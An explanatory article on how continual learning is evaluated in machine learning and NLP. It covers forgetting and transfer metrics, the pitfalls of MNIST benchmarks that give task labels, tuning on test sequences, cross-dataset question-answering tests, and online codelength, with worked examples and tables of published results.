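# Evaluating continual learning in NLP: fixed benchmarks and generalisation to unseen tasks

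## How continual learning is scored, and what the score leaves out

Continual learning, also called lifelong or incremental learning, is a branch of machine learning in which one model trains on tasks or data that arrive in sequence, with little or no access to the earlier data. In ordinary training, developers gather and shuffle all the examples beforehand, and the model can pass over them as often as it needs to. In natural language processing (NLP), the field of software that handles human language, a task might be sorting reviews into positive and negative, answering questions about a passage, or writing a summary. Ke and Liu (2022), in *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks*, point out that language models go out of date as viruses mutate and usage shifts, dialogue systems need new skills, and systems that classify opinions must handle newly released products. Retraining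 from scratch each time is expensive.

Researchers usually train a model on a fixed list of tasks, called the task sequence, and then test it on the same tasks. This measures how much the model has retained. The standard scores barely measure whether its training would help with a task that was not on the list.

### Why networks forget

A neural network stores what it has learned in a single set of numbers, its weights. Training on a task adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures error on that task's examples. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022) uses this to explain catastrophic forgetting. When the network trains on a second task, the loss no longer includes mistakes on the first. The weights change to suit the second task, and performance on the first can fall sharply. In principle, training would minimise the average loss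 over every task so far, but that average can't be computed without the old examples, which are no longer available. Multi-task training uses all the tasks at once and does minimise the average, so researchers often use it as a reference point.

Freezing a model's weights would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent learning. This tension is called the stability-plasticity dilemma, where stability means keeping old skills and plasticity means acquiring new ones. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) called the failure of plasticity intransigence and measured it as the gap between the accuracy of a reference model with access to all the data and that of the continual learner on a task it has just finished. Reducing forgetting usually increases intransigence, since the more tightly a method protects old tasks, the worse it learns new ones.

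Most methods belong to one of three families, and many combine them.

- Replay methods keep a small store of old examples, or train a generator to imitate them, and mix these into the training on each new task. Stored examples take up space and may raise privacy problems, and Ke and Liu report that language models have trouble generating good imitations for some tasks, summarisation among them.
- Penalty methods, also called regularisation, add a term to the new task's loss that grows when weights important to earlier tasks change. The best-known, elastic weight consolidation, adds α × Σ Ω(k) × (θ(k) − θ_old(k))², where θ(k) is a weight, θ_old(k) its value after the earlier task, Ω(k) an estimate of its importance to that task, and α the overall strength of the penalty.
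- Added-module methods give each task its own parameters and leave the old ones alone. Tasks then cannot overwrite each other, but they also have less opportunity to share what they have in common, and the system generally needs to know which task a test example belongs to.

How badly a network forgets depends a good deal on the set-up. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained large pretrained robot-control models on one manipulation task after another with no protection against forgetting, and the models forgot almost nothing. They used reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward) and low-rank adaptation, which confines training to a small set of extra parameters. When they replaced the reinforcement learning with supervised training on one group of tasks, average success at the end of the sequence fell from 81.2% to 29.9%. It fell further still when they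 used a small network or trained all the weights. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, still describe forgetting as the central obstacle for large language models.

### The accuracy matrix and the standard metrics

The usual bookkeeping comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After the model finishes each task, the experimenter tests it on every task in the sequence, including those still to come. Write a(j,i) for the accuracy on task i after training on task j. With T tasks the results fill a square matrix with T rows and T columns. Here is an invented one for three tasks:

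| | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The diagonal holds the model's score on each task just after it learned that task. Scores on earlier tasks lie below the diagonal, and scores on tasks it has not yet trained on lie above it.

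**Average accuracy** is the mean of the last row:

A = [a(T,1) + a(T,2) + … + a(T,T)] / T

In the example this is (0.75 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.833. Papers most often use this measure as their main result. A model can reach the same score by learning each task moderately well and retaining it, or by learning it very well and then forgetting some of it.

**The forgetting measure** takes each task except the last and compares its best earlier accuracy with its final accuracy:

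f(i) = max over j < T of a(j,i), minus a(T,i)

F = [f(1) + … + f(T−1)] / (T−1)

Task 1 fell from 0.90 to 0.75 and task 2 from 0.90 to 0.85, so F = (0.15 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10.

**Backward transfer** is the effect of later training on tasks learned earlier. It starts from the diagonal instead of the best earlier score:

BWT = the mean, over i = 1 to T−1, of a(T,i) − a(i,i)

Here it comes to (−0.15 − 0.05) / 2 = −0.10, the forgetting measure with its sign reversed, because both tasks peaked immediately after their own training. The two measures can differ if a task improves after its own training. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a first task whose accuracy is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four rounds of training. The task has lost 0.3 from its peak but only 0.2 from its first score. They use the maximum because measuring from the first score ignores the improvement in the second round.

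**Forward transfer** is the effect of earlier training on a later task, measured before the model trains on that task:

FWT = the mean, over i = 2 to T, of a(i−1,i) − b(i)

In the 2017 definition, b(i) is the accuracy of an untrained network with random weights on task i. If that baseline is 0.30 for both later tasks, the differences are 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 and 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05, and forward transfer is their average, 0.025. Training on the first two tasks slightly improved accuracy on the third before the model had trained on it.

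**Learning curve area** measures speed, and it needs a finer record than the matrix. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, test the model on the current task after every mini-batch, the small group of examples behind a single weight update. Let Z(b) be the accuracy on a task after b mini-batches of that task, averaged over all tasks. Then:

LCA(β) = [Z(0) + Z(1) + … + Z(β)] / (β + 1)

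Suppose one model's average accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.60, 0.80 and then 0.90 over the first three mini-batches, while another's rises from 0.30 to 0.40, 0.50 and then 0.90. Both reach 0.90, but the areas under their learning curves are 0.65 and 0.525. LCA(0) is the average score before any training on the task. Online codelength, an NLP measure based on a similar idea, counts the bits needed to transmit a task's labels while the model learns the task.

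These metrics are still in use. Chen and colleagues list average performance, forgetting, forward transfer and backward transfer as the four main measures for large language models. However, papers calculate forward transfer in different ways. Chen and colleagues subtract the score of a model trained only on the task being tested. If such models reached 0.90 on tasks 2 and 3, forward transfer in the example would be −0.575 instead of 0.025. Sodhani and colleagues subtract nothing and average every entry above the diagonal, which gives 0.317. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) uses a(0,i), the score before the first task in the sequence, while *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports two versions, one against the base model and one against a model trained on the single task. The choice matters more for pretrained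 language models than it did for networks that started from random weights, because a pretrained model may do quite well on task 3 before the sequence begins. Comparing it with a randomly initialised model would wrongly attribute the benefit of pretraining to the sequence.

### Two models with the same matrix

Suppose that two models both produce the matrix above, but on a fourth task from outside the sequence, one scores 0.40 and the other 0.65. Average accuracy, forgetting, backward transfer and forward transfer are all calculated from the matrix, with at most a baseline subtracted, so they are identical for the two models, as any other metric calculated this way would be. Learning curve area uses additional measurements and might happen to differ, but those measurements also come from the three tasks in the sequence.

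In the paper that introduced the forgetting measure, Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that they score a method on past and present tasks "in the hope" that the result will reflect its behaviour on future, unseen ones. Testing that assumption requires a held-out task, one used neither to train the model in the sequence nor to tune the method.

Hu and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in robotics, adding success on held-out tasks to the standard metrics. On a group of tasks about spatial arrangement, plain sequential training averaged 81.2% success and a replay method averaged 80.2%, both with less than one percentage point of forgetting. On the held-out tasks, they scored 57.1% and 49.2% respectively. The starting model had scored 51.5%, so sequential training improved the model on tasks it had never trained on, while replay made it slightly worse at them. Multi-task training had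 the best average on the training tasks, 85.8%, but scored 51.2% on the held-out ones, about the same as the starting model. A method that added separate weights for each task showed no forgetting and, for the same reason, no change on the held-out tasks.

The invented example is an imperfect analogy because the real matrices were not identical. Forward transfer was 3.9 for sequential training and −2.3 for replay, so here one of the standard metrics correctly ranked sequential training above replay.

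### Why forward transfer is only a partial remedy

Forward transfer is the one standard matrix metric that uses scores from before a task's own training. It is useful, but it does not always agree with held-out performance. In Hu and colleagues' study, on a second group of tasks about handling different objects, elastic weight consolidation had the highest forward transfer, 10.0 against 6.4 for replay, but replay scored slightly higher on the held-out tasks, 26.7% against 25.3%. The held-out gap is small enough that it could be noise from three training runs, but elastic weight consolidation's clear lead in forward transfer did not come with a visible lead on the held-out tasks.

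One problem is that the "future" task is the next item in the same suite, often a slice of the same dataset. For example, one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's sequences divides a single collection of 100 image classes into 20 tasks of five classes each. Suites are also short. Chen and colleagues put most benchmarks at 5 to 15 tasks, which leaves 4 to 14 measurements of forward transfer, and they add that papers rarely report forward transfer.

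Some models cannot attempt a task before they train on it, because they are given only its number in the list and cannot work out from that what it requires. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato identified tasks this way, so they expected no significant positive forward transfer, and they left zero-shot learning (performing a task without any examples of it) to later work. A model given a description of the task can attempt it before training. In the A-GEM paper, Chaudhry and colleagues imagine a model that has learned feather colours and beak shapes separately. Told to look for yellow feathers and a red beak, it could recognise a bird with that combination without having seen one before.

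Every method also has hyperparameters, which are settings that the developer chooses, such as the size of each weight update or the strength of a penalty. The A-GEM paper describes the common way of tuning them, in which developers run through the whole task sequence many times with different settings, pick the best, and report the result on the test examples of the same tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato likewise searched over a grid of settings and reported the best results for each model. The "unseen" next task may therefore already have influenced the choice of settings before forward transfer is calculated. Chaudhry and colleagues proposed setting aside 3 of 20 tasks for tuning and using the other 17 for the final training and test. This removes the direct overlap, but they assume that all 20 come from the same distribution of tasks, so the final test still covers only familiar kinds of task.

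Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, went further by tuning methods on one dataset and testing them on another. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings with five orderings of the classes, chose the best combination on the first dataset, and tested it unchanged on a second with the same number of tasks and classes. Across more than 8,000 experiments in image classification, most of the leading methods failed to match their reported performance. In one comparison, both datasets came from the same large image collection and differed only in which 100 classes they contained. Newer methods generally did better on the first dataset, as their papers had claimed, but on the second, several of the newest did worse than methods published years earlier. Because the datasets were so similar, it is unlikely that the second was simply much harder.

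This is strong evidence that tuning on the test sequence inflates scores, at least for images. But it concerns the method rather than what a trained model can do, because Cha and Cho still trained each model on the second dataset's classes before testing it on them. A method may carry over well to a new sequence yet produce models that fail on any task outside it, so methods and trained models need separate tests.

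### Three kinds of generalisation

Much of the confusion comes from the word "generalisation", which can refer to new examples, a new dataset or a new task. For instance, a model that has learned to label film reviews as positive or negative could be tested on film reviews it hasn't seen, on a different dataset of reviews, or on a task other than sentiment classification.

If a classifier is trained on film reviews, testing it on other reviews from the same collection shows whether it generalises to new examples, which is what people ordinarily mean when they say a classifier generalises. Every entry on or below the diagonal of the accuracy matrix measures this, because the experimenter keeps the test examples out of training. A continual learner with a high average accuracy has therefore generalised to new examples of each task in its sequence.

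Testing the same model on reviews of household appliances measures generalisation to a new dataset. The question and labels stay the same, but the vocabulary, writers and subject change. Ke and Liu point out that saying a unit sucks is praise for a vacuum cleaner but a complaint about almost anything else. A model could score very well on held-out film reviews and still get this wrong, because it has learned only what signals approval in that collection.

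A model asked to summarise the reviews, or to answer questions about them, must generalise to a new task, because the required output is different as well. It needs either a description of the task or a handful of examples. When it is given examples, researchers report a few-shot score. *Continual Lifelong Learning in Natural Language Processing* (Biesialska, Biesialska and Costa-jussà, 2020) calls for datasets and metrics that capture this kind of generalisation to new, unseen tasks.

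Whether a new dataset counts as a new task depends partly on the benchmark's designers. Many NLP sequences treat classifying opinions about each type of product as a separate task, although the labels never change. Forward transfer in such a sequence measures generalisation to a new dataset, though the formula is defined in terms of tasks. In a sequence that moves from classification to summarisation to question answering, the same formula measures generalisation to a new kind of task, which is considerably harder. Two papers can therefore report the same forward transfer, with the same baseline, and provide evidence of quite different abilities.

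## Digit recognition: how the test setup decides which method looks good

The later criticism of continual-learning tests in NLP starts from a 2018 paper by Farquhar and Gal about images of handwritten digits. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* argued that the usual experiments made penalty methods, which discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, look better than they were. On one common test, these methods appeared to have almost solved forgetting. When Farquhar and Gal stopped telling the model which task each image came from, the same methods forgot every task but the last.

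### Three tests from one set of digits

MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It is a single dataset, so researchers have to turn it into a sequence of tasks.

In Permuted MNIST, the first task is ordinary digit recognition. For each later task, the experimenter picks one random rearrangement of the pixels and applies it to every image. An image of a 3 is still labelled 3, but it looks like static to a person. A typical sequence has ten tasks, all with the same ten possible answers.

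Split MNIST keeps the images unchanged and divides the digits into five tasks: 0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on up to 8 or 9. Most papers used a multi-headed network, which has a separate pair of output units for each task, and the experimenter specifies which pair to use. The network therefore only has to choose between 0 and 1 when it is shown a 1.

Single-headed Split MNIST, which has one shared output, uses the same images in the same order, but the network must choose among all ten digits with no hint about the task.

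### The same methods with separate and shared outputs

Farquhar and Gal compared generative replay with two penalty methods, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and variational continual learning (VCL). VCL represents each weight as a probability distribution and penalises departures from the distribution learned on earlier tasks. For generative replay, they mixed 6,000 generated images of each old digit into the training data for later tasks. *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2019) describes this version of replay in more detail.

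All the methods did about equally well with separate outputs, but with a shared output, EWC and VCL forgot the old digits completely, while generative replay averaged 96%. Replay was slow, taking about 18 minutes to train the classifier and 34 to train the generators. A shortened version took 10 minutes in all and still reached 90%.

VCL with a shared output did much better when it could also retrain on 40 stored images from each task. But the results were just as good when Farquhar and Gal kept the stored images and removed the penalty.

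Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, give exact figures for a wider set of methods. These are average accuracies in per cent at the end of the sequence, over ten runs:

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split MNIST, separate outputs | Split MNIST, shared output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training (Adam) | 74.1 | 93.5 | 19.7 |
| Ordinary sequential training (Adagrad) | 92.0 | 98.1 | 19.8 |
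| Equal penalty on every weight | 91.1 | 98.2 | 22.5 |
| EWC | 91.0 | 97.7 | 19.8 |
| Replay of stored images | 95.2 | 99.4 | 90.8 |
| Generative replay | 95.1 | 99.5 | 91.2 |
| Multi-task training | 97.9 | 99.5 | 97.5 |

Models trained with EWC and models trained with no protection against forgetting both scored near 20% because they classified the last of the five tasks almost perfectly and got everything else wrong, which gives an average accuracy of about (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 5 = 20%.

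Adam and Adagrad are standard procedures for updating weights, and neither was designed to prevent forgetting. Yet with separate outputs, switching from Adam to Adagrad was enough to match EWC. A crude penalty that treats every weight as equally important also matched EWC, although EWC is designed to estimate which weights matter. Ordinary training already scores 93% to 98%, so the test has very little room to show that a specialised method is better.

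With a shared output, the simple replay method did nearly as well as generative replay. Hsu and colleagues limited its extra memory to what a variant of EWC needs for its penalty, which was enough for about 1,100 images. When they compressed the images and stored 4,400, accuracy rose to 95.6%, above generative replay. Their figures for generative replay come from a parallel study by van de Ven and Tolias, so the two studies do not independently confirm that result. Hsu and colleagues ran EWC separately, and *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) reports almost the same drop in accuracy, from 98.6% with separate outputs to 20.0% with a shared one.

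### Why the task label makes such a difference

With a shared output, the model has to work out which task an image belongs to as well as which of that task's digits it shows. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes this split, which can be written as:

P(digit | image) = P(task | image) × P(digit | image, task)

When the model is told the task, the first factor is 1 for that task and 0 for the others, so the model has to estimate only the second factor.

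Farquhar and Gal give the example of a network that has just finished the fourth task, telling 6 from 7, and is shown a 1. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.90 to 7, 0.08 to 1, 0.01 to 0 and 0.01 to the remaining digits. With a shared output, it predicts 7. If the experimenter restricts the choice to 0 and 1, it predicts 1, with a probability of 0.08 / 0.09, or about 89%. The network can still tell 0 from 1 but no longer recognises when an image is one of those two digits.

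Task labels can help during training too. When a network with a shared output trains on 2s and 3s, none of the images is a 0 or a 1, so training pushes the outputs for those digits towards zero. With separate outputs, researchers often train only the outputs for the current pair of digits, which leaves the older outputs as they were.

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, suggest a more basic reason why penalties fail here. A network that learns to tell 2 from 3 while preserving what it knew about 0 and 1 has never had to tell 1 from 2. Penalties only protect what the network has already learned, so they cannot teach it this comparison. Replay can, because it trains the network on old and new digits together.

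Chaudhry and colleagues had already pointed out that in the extreme case, where each task contains only one class, the task label identifies the class.

Separate outputs also make the test a poor check on the theory behind VCL. The derivation assumes the model learns one function throughout the sequence, but Farquhar later noted in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) that a network with separate outputs learns several functions that share some weights.

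### Why scrambled digits are an easy case

Permuted MNIST has a shared output and does not supply task labels, yet EWC scored 91% on it. Farquhar and Gal explain that the scrambled images in a new task look nothing like the earlier ones, so the network's initial predictions for them are not confident.

When a classifier trains on an example, the gradient for each output determines how far training pushes that output. For output k, the gradient is p(k) − y(k), where p(k) is the probability that the network assigns to class k, and y(k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Suppose a network that has learned the digits 0 to 4 is shown its first 7 and assigns a probability of 0.98 to its being a 1. The gradient on the output for 1 is 0.98, so training pushes hard on something the network learned earlier and should retain. If the network had instead assigned equal probability to all ten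 digits, the gradient on that output would be only 0.10.

The penalty in EWC or VCL does not depend on the new images. It can counteract small gradients but not large ones.

To check this, Farquhar and Gal trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then began training it on 5 to 9. In a second experiment, they trained on all the ordinary digits and then on scrambled ones. Early in the new task, they measured the entropy of the network's predictions, which is close to zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on one answer. The entropy averaged 0.003 for the new digits and 0.453 for the scrambled ones. Over 100 runs, the gradients in the final layer were also much larger for the new digits, in absolute terms and relative to the penalty.

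Farquhar and Gal multiplied the penalty by 10, 100 and 1,000 on Split MNIST with a shared output, but none of these changes improved the results significantly. They concluded that the penalty was too weak and also pushed the weights in the wrong direction.

Hsu and colleagues' results also suggest that similarity between tasks matters. In one version of Split MNIST, they used just two shared outputs, one for the first digit of each pair and one for the second. As in Permuted MNIST, the model received no task label and did not need to identify the task. EWC scored 58.9% on this version and 91.0% on Permuted MNIST, even though the latter had twice as many tasks and five times as many possible answers. The comparison is imperfect because the two-output version also groups unrelated digits under one label.

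### Five requirements for a test

Farquhar and Gal thought that any single shared benchmark would be too narrow for such varied applications, so they proposed five minimum requirements instead:

- **Later tasks should resemble earlier ones.** New examples should at least sometimes lead the model to predict an old class with confidence. A hospital's new patients are similar to its previous patients but may differ in ways that matter, and this is when forgetting is worst.
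- **All tasks should share an output.** Separate outputs make the problem much easier, so a paper that uses them should say so prominently.
- **The model should not receive task labels at test time.** If the labels were available, developers could often train a separate model for each task and would not need continual learning. Many applications have no such labels.
- **The model should not retrain on old tasks.** Privacy law may require a developer to delete old data, and keeping even a small sample could break the rules. In other applications there is too much data to go through again.
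- **There should be more than two tasks.** A method may protect one earlier task and fail with several. EWC, for example, estimates the importance of each weight using an approximation that is accurate only near the weights' values at the time. After many tasks, the weights may have moved too far for the estimate to hold.

Split MNIST with a shared output can meet all five requirements if the experimenter saves no old images. When Farquhar and Gal wrote their paper, they knew of no penalty method that had performed well on a test that met all five.

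They have weaker evidence for banning retraining than for requiring a shared output. When they let the methods cycle through all five tasks five times, the shared-output test still separated the penalty methods from those that used old examples. They acknowledged that retraining may not make a failing method look successful. They object to it mainly because the old data is no longer available in some applications.

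The number of tasks can matter even when the model receives task labels. Hsu and colleagues built a sequence of 78 two-class tasks from five image datasets and gave each task its own output. Ordinary training with Adam reached 58.1%, compared with 82.1% for a variant of EWC with a well-tuned penalty strength. The five-task version could not show this advantage. But with a badly chosen penalty strength, the same variant reached only 61.1%, while Adagrad reached 77.9% without such tuning.

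### Would harder pictures fix the problem?

Farquhar and Gal argued that replacing MNIST, which is a very easy dataset, with harder images would not help, because a test with separate outputs leaves out the same part of the problem whatever the images show. They repeated the experiment on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of ten types of clothing. Accuracy was lower, but the ranking was the same. The methods scored similarly with separate outputs, but with a shared output EWC and VCL failed while the methods that used old examples did not.

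Van de Ven and colleagues later ran a harder test using CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs in 100 classes, divided into ten tasks. EWC's accuracy fell from 76.3% with separate outputs to 8.2% with a shared output, barely above the 7.7% for ordinary sequential training. That supports Farquhar and Gal's argument, but standard generative replay also fell, from 71.4% to 9.7%. Replaying 100 stored photographs per class gave 37.6%, and multi-task training gave 49.8%.

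Generative replay therefore succeeded on digits partly because digits are easy to imitate, a limitation that van de Ven and Tolias had pointed out in 2019. Easy data can make a method look stronger than it is even when the test is well designed, and switching to harder data does not fix a test that reveals which task each example belongs to.

### When supplying the task label is reasonable

Some applications do provide the task label. *Continuum* (2021), which describes a software library for building continual-learning tests, gives the example of a robot that has learned to walk and to jump. The robot can't work out from its surroundings which to do, so someone has to tell it. Van de Ven and colleagues compare having the label to playing several sports and always knowing which one is being played.

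Farquhar and Gal accept such exceptions. They ask authors to meet each requirement or state that they have not. They also mention that VCL's developers were mainly interested in adapting quickly to new tasks, and so had reason to assume labels and keep a little old data.

If the task label is available, forgetting is easy to avoid by training a separate network for each task. Van de Ven and colleagues used this as a baseline, dividing the same total number of weights among the separate networks. On Split MNIST, this baseline scored 99.57%, ahead of EWC at 99.06% and generative replay at 99.50%. On CIFAR-100 it scored 76.8%, and only two continual-learning methods did better, with 78.6% and 79.1%. To beat this baseline, a method generally has to use what it learned on one task to improve on another, so the baseline is a more informative comparison than ordinary sequential training.

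The same question arises with language models. *GRID* (Tiwari, Pal and colleagues, 2025) examined methods that keep the language model's weights fixed and train a soft prompt for each task, which is a short series of learned numbers placed before the input. Reported results for several of these methods show almost no forgetting, but the methods rely on a task label to select the right prompt. Without the label, performance on earlier tasks fell substantially. In one example, the model had to say how two sentences were related. The correct answer was "entailment", but it answered "4.0", which is not a possible answer for that task. Supplying a label may be fair when a written request makes the task clear, as it often does, but a system that receives mixed text with no instructions has to work out the task itself.

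### What the five requirements do not cover

Farquhar and Gal called their list a starting point and suggested harder versions, such as tasks that change gradually or begin without announcement. Results also depend on where the experimenter draws the line between tasks. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, trained a small network to imitate another network whose behaviour slowly drifted. They divided the same drift into more or fewer tasks while keeping total computation fixed. With finer divisions, the network forgot more of the material unlike the final task and retained more of the material similar to it. Two studies could therefore meet all five of Farquhar and Gal's requirements and still measure different amounts of forgetting because they divided the same data differently.

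All five requirements also concern tasks on which the model has trained. In Split MNIST with a shared output, every test image is new, but it shows one of the ten digits from the training sequence. A score of 96% is good evidence that the network generalises to new examples, but it is no evidence about a new task such as recognising letters, for which the network has no outputs.

Farquhar and Gal ran one experiment with digits that the model had not yet trained on, checking whether its uncertainty was higher for those digits than for familiar ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, generative replay scored 1 and VCL scored 0.76. The experiment did not test whether a model's earlier training would help it learn the new digits.

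## A question-answering model tested on other datasets

A network can do well on the digit tests by retaining what it learned, even if it can't use that knowledge elsewhere. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) examined both abilities in language models. They defined general linguistic intelligence as the ability to reuse knowledge of a language, including its vocabulary, grammar and conventions of use, to adapt quickly to new tasks. They tested models that answered questions well on one dataset on four others. They also measured how quickly the models learned, and trained them further to see what the models forgot.

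They complained that new datasets tended to be easy to solve "with little in the way of generalization or abstraction". Paid online workers were producing ever larger datasets that might not resemble the language they were meant to represent. Researchers rarely tested a model on all the datasets available for a task, so a high score could make the task look solved when the model had only learned one dataset. The usual scores also did not reflect whether a model could learn from few examples.

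### Learning a dataset and learning a task

The starting dataset was SQuAD, which has almost 90,000 training questions about passages from Wikipedia. The answer to each question is a stretch of text from the passage. F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Yogatama and colleagues took two pretrained models, BERT (110 million weights) and ELMo (almost 100 million), added further layers to ELMo, and trained both on SQuAD. They then tested both on other question-answering datasets without training them on those datasets. TriviaQA has questions written by trivia enthusiasts, with supporting text collected afterwards. In QuAC, a student questions a teacher about a Wikipedia article. QA-SRL asks about the roles that people and things play in a sentence, such as who did what, and QA-ZRE asks for facts stated in a text.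 The last column below comes from a separate experiment, in which BERT trained on all of these datasets and two others in mixed order.

| Test dataset | BERT, trained on SQuAD only | ELMo, trained on SQuAD only | BERT, trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.5 | 81.8 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA | 35.6 | 32.9 | 72.5 |
| QuAC | 56.2 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| QA-SRL | 77.5 | 68.7 | 85.0 |
| QA-ZRE | 55.3 | 60.2 | 88.2 |

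Yogatama and colleagues concluded that there is a substantial gap between learning a task and learning a dataset, and the last column helps show how large it is. BERT scored 30 points lower on QuAC than on SQuAD, but training on QuAC raised its score by only 3.8 points, so most of that difference probably reflects how hard QuAC is. Training on TriviaQA and QA-ZRE raised the scores on those datasets by 36.9 and 32.9 points. The TriviaQA figure comes from only 300 test questions, but a difference of that size is unlikely to be noise.

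ELMo did worse than BERT on SQuAD but better on QA-ZRE, so the ranking on the training dataset did not hold everywhere.

TriviaQA and QuAC are new datasets for a familiar task. QA-SRL and QA-ZRE are harder to classify because researchers made them by rewriting two other language tasks as questions. BERT's best result outside SQuAD was on QA-SRL. In all four datasets, however, the answer is still a stretch of text. BERT needed a new final layer for each kind of output, so the SQuAD model could not produce an answer for a task such as deciding whether two sentences contradict each other.

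### What further training erased

Yogatama and colleagues next trained the SQuAD models further on either TriviaQA or MNLI. In MNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Performance on SQuAD fell rapidly with either dataset. They tried a wide range of learning rates, which set the size of each weight update, but no model that did well on the new dataset kept its performance on SQuAD.

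MNLI has its own final layer, so training on it did not change the question-answering layer. The damage must have come from changes in the layers that the two tasks share. On Split MNIST, separate outputs alone had nearly eliminated forgetting.

The TriviaQA result also fits the idea that BERT had learned a dataset rather than a task, since training on a second question-answering dataset made it worse at SQuAD. When BERT was trained on SQuAD, TriviaQA and MNLI in turn, training on MNLI did not reduce its SQuAD score any further, but it did make the model forget TriviaQA.

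Mixed-order training avoided most of this. At each step, Yogatama and colleagues picked a dataset at random and trained on a batch of its examples. After 200,000 steps, BERT scored 85.4 on SQuAD, only 1.1 points below the model trained on SQuAD alone, and reached 81.1% accuracy on MNLI. One network could therefore perform all the tasks, but mixed-order training is multi-task training rather than continual learning.

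### Online codelength

A final score does not show how much training a model needed to reach it. Yogatama and colleagues compare two models. One reaches 90% accuracy after 100 examples and then stops improving. The other needs a million examples to reach 90% and levels off at 92%. The first arguably learns better, despite its lower final score. To capture this difference, they used online codelength, which *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) had applied to image classifiers.

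The measure is easiest to understand as a problem of sending messages. Alice has a set of inputs and their labels, while Bob has only the inputs. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She could train a network and send him its weights, but there are far too many of them. Instead, they agree on a starting network and a training procedure, and proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the first label using a uniform code, which treats all possible labels as equally likely. With K possible labels this costs log₂ K bits.
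2. Both train their copies of the network on the first example. Because they follow the same procedure, the copies stay identical.
3. The network assigns a probability to each possible label for the second input. Alice sends the correct one using a code based on those probabilities. If its probability is p, it costs −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 costs 3.
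4. Both train on the first two examples, Alice sends the third label, and so on until Bob has them all.

For N examples, the total is:

L = log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y(i) | x(i), θ(i−1)), summed over i = 2 to N

Here x(i) is the i-th input, y(i) its correct label, and θ(i−1) the network's weights after training on the first i−1 examples. A network that predicts the labels well after training on only a few examples gives a short code.

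Suppose there are four examples and two possible labels. The first label costs log₂ 2 = 1 bit for any learner. Two learners then assign these probabilities to the correct labels:

| Example | Learner A: probability | Learner A: bits | Learner B: probability | Learner B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | uniform code | 1.00 | uniform code | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
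| 4 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Total | | 1.46 | | 2.81 |

B ends with the better predictions, but A has the shorter code because it learned faster.

Retraining after every example would be very expensive with a large dataset, so in practice researchers divide the examples into M blocks. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code and each later block using a network trained on all the blocks before it:

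L = n(1) × log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y(i) | x(i), θ(s−1)), summed over every example i in blocks s = 2 to M

In this version, n(1) is the number of examples in the first block and θ(s−1) is the network after training on blocks 1 to s−1. Yogatama and colleagues used eight blocks of 10,000 examples for SQuAD and ten blocks of 40,000 for MNLI. They chose the training settings for each block using earlier blocks, so they did not tune on the examples they were about to score. For their F1 scores, however, they tuned the models on the same validation examples they used to calculate the reported results.

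Codelength depends on the model's confidence as well as its accuracy, while the area under the learning curve depends only on accuracy. A few-shot test measures a single point early on that curve.

Memorisation does not shorten the code, because the network has to predict each label before training on it. For example, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained a small classifier to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo's internal representations. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of classifier to predict it. With ELMo's lowest layer, the classifier was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173. The classifier could learn an arbitrary tag for each word, but needed more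 examples to do so.

### A small gain in F1 and a large one in codelength

For their main test, Yogatama and colleagues gave BERT and ELMo 100,000 steps of extra supervised training on TriviaQA, QuAC, QA-SRL, QA-ZRE and sentence-pair tasks, in mixed order. They then trained these models on SQuAD and compared them with models that had only their original pretraining.

| Model | Final F1 on SQuAD | Codelength in kilobits |
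|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.5 | 102.4 |
| BERT with earlier supervised training | 87.1 | 31.7 |
| ELMo | 81.8 | 113.0 |
| ELMo with earlier supervised training | 82.3 | 54.5 |

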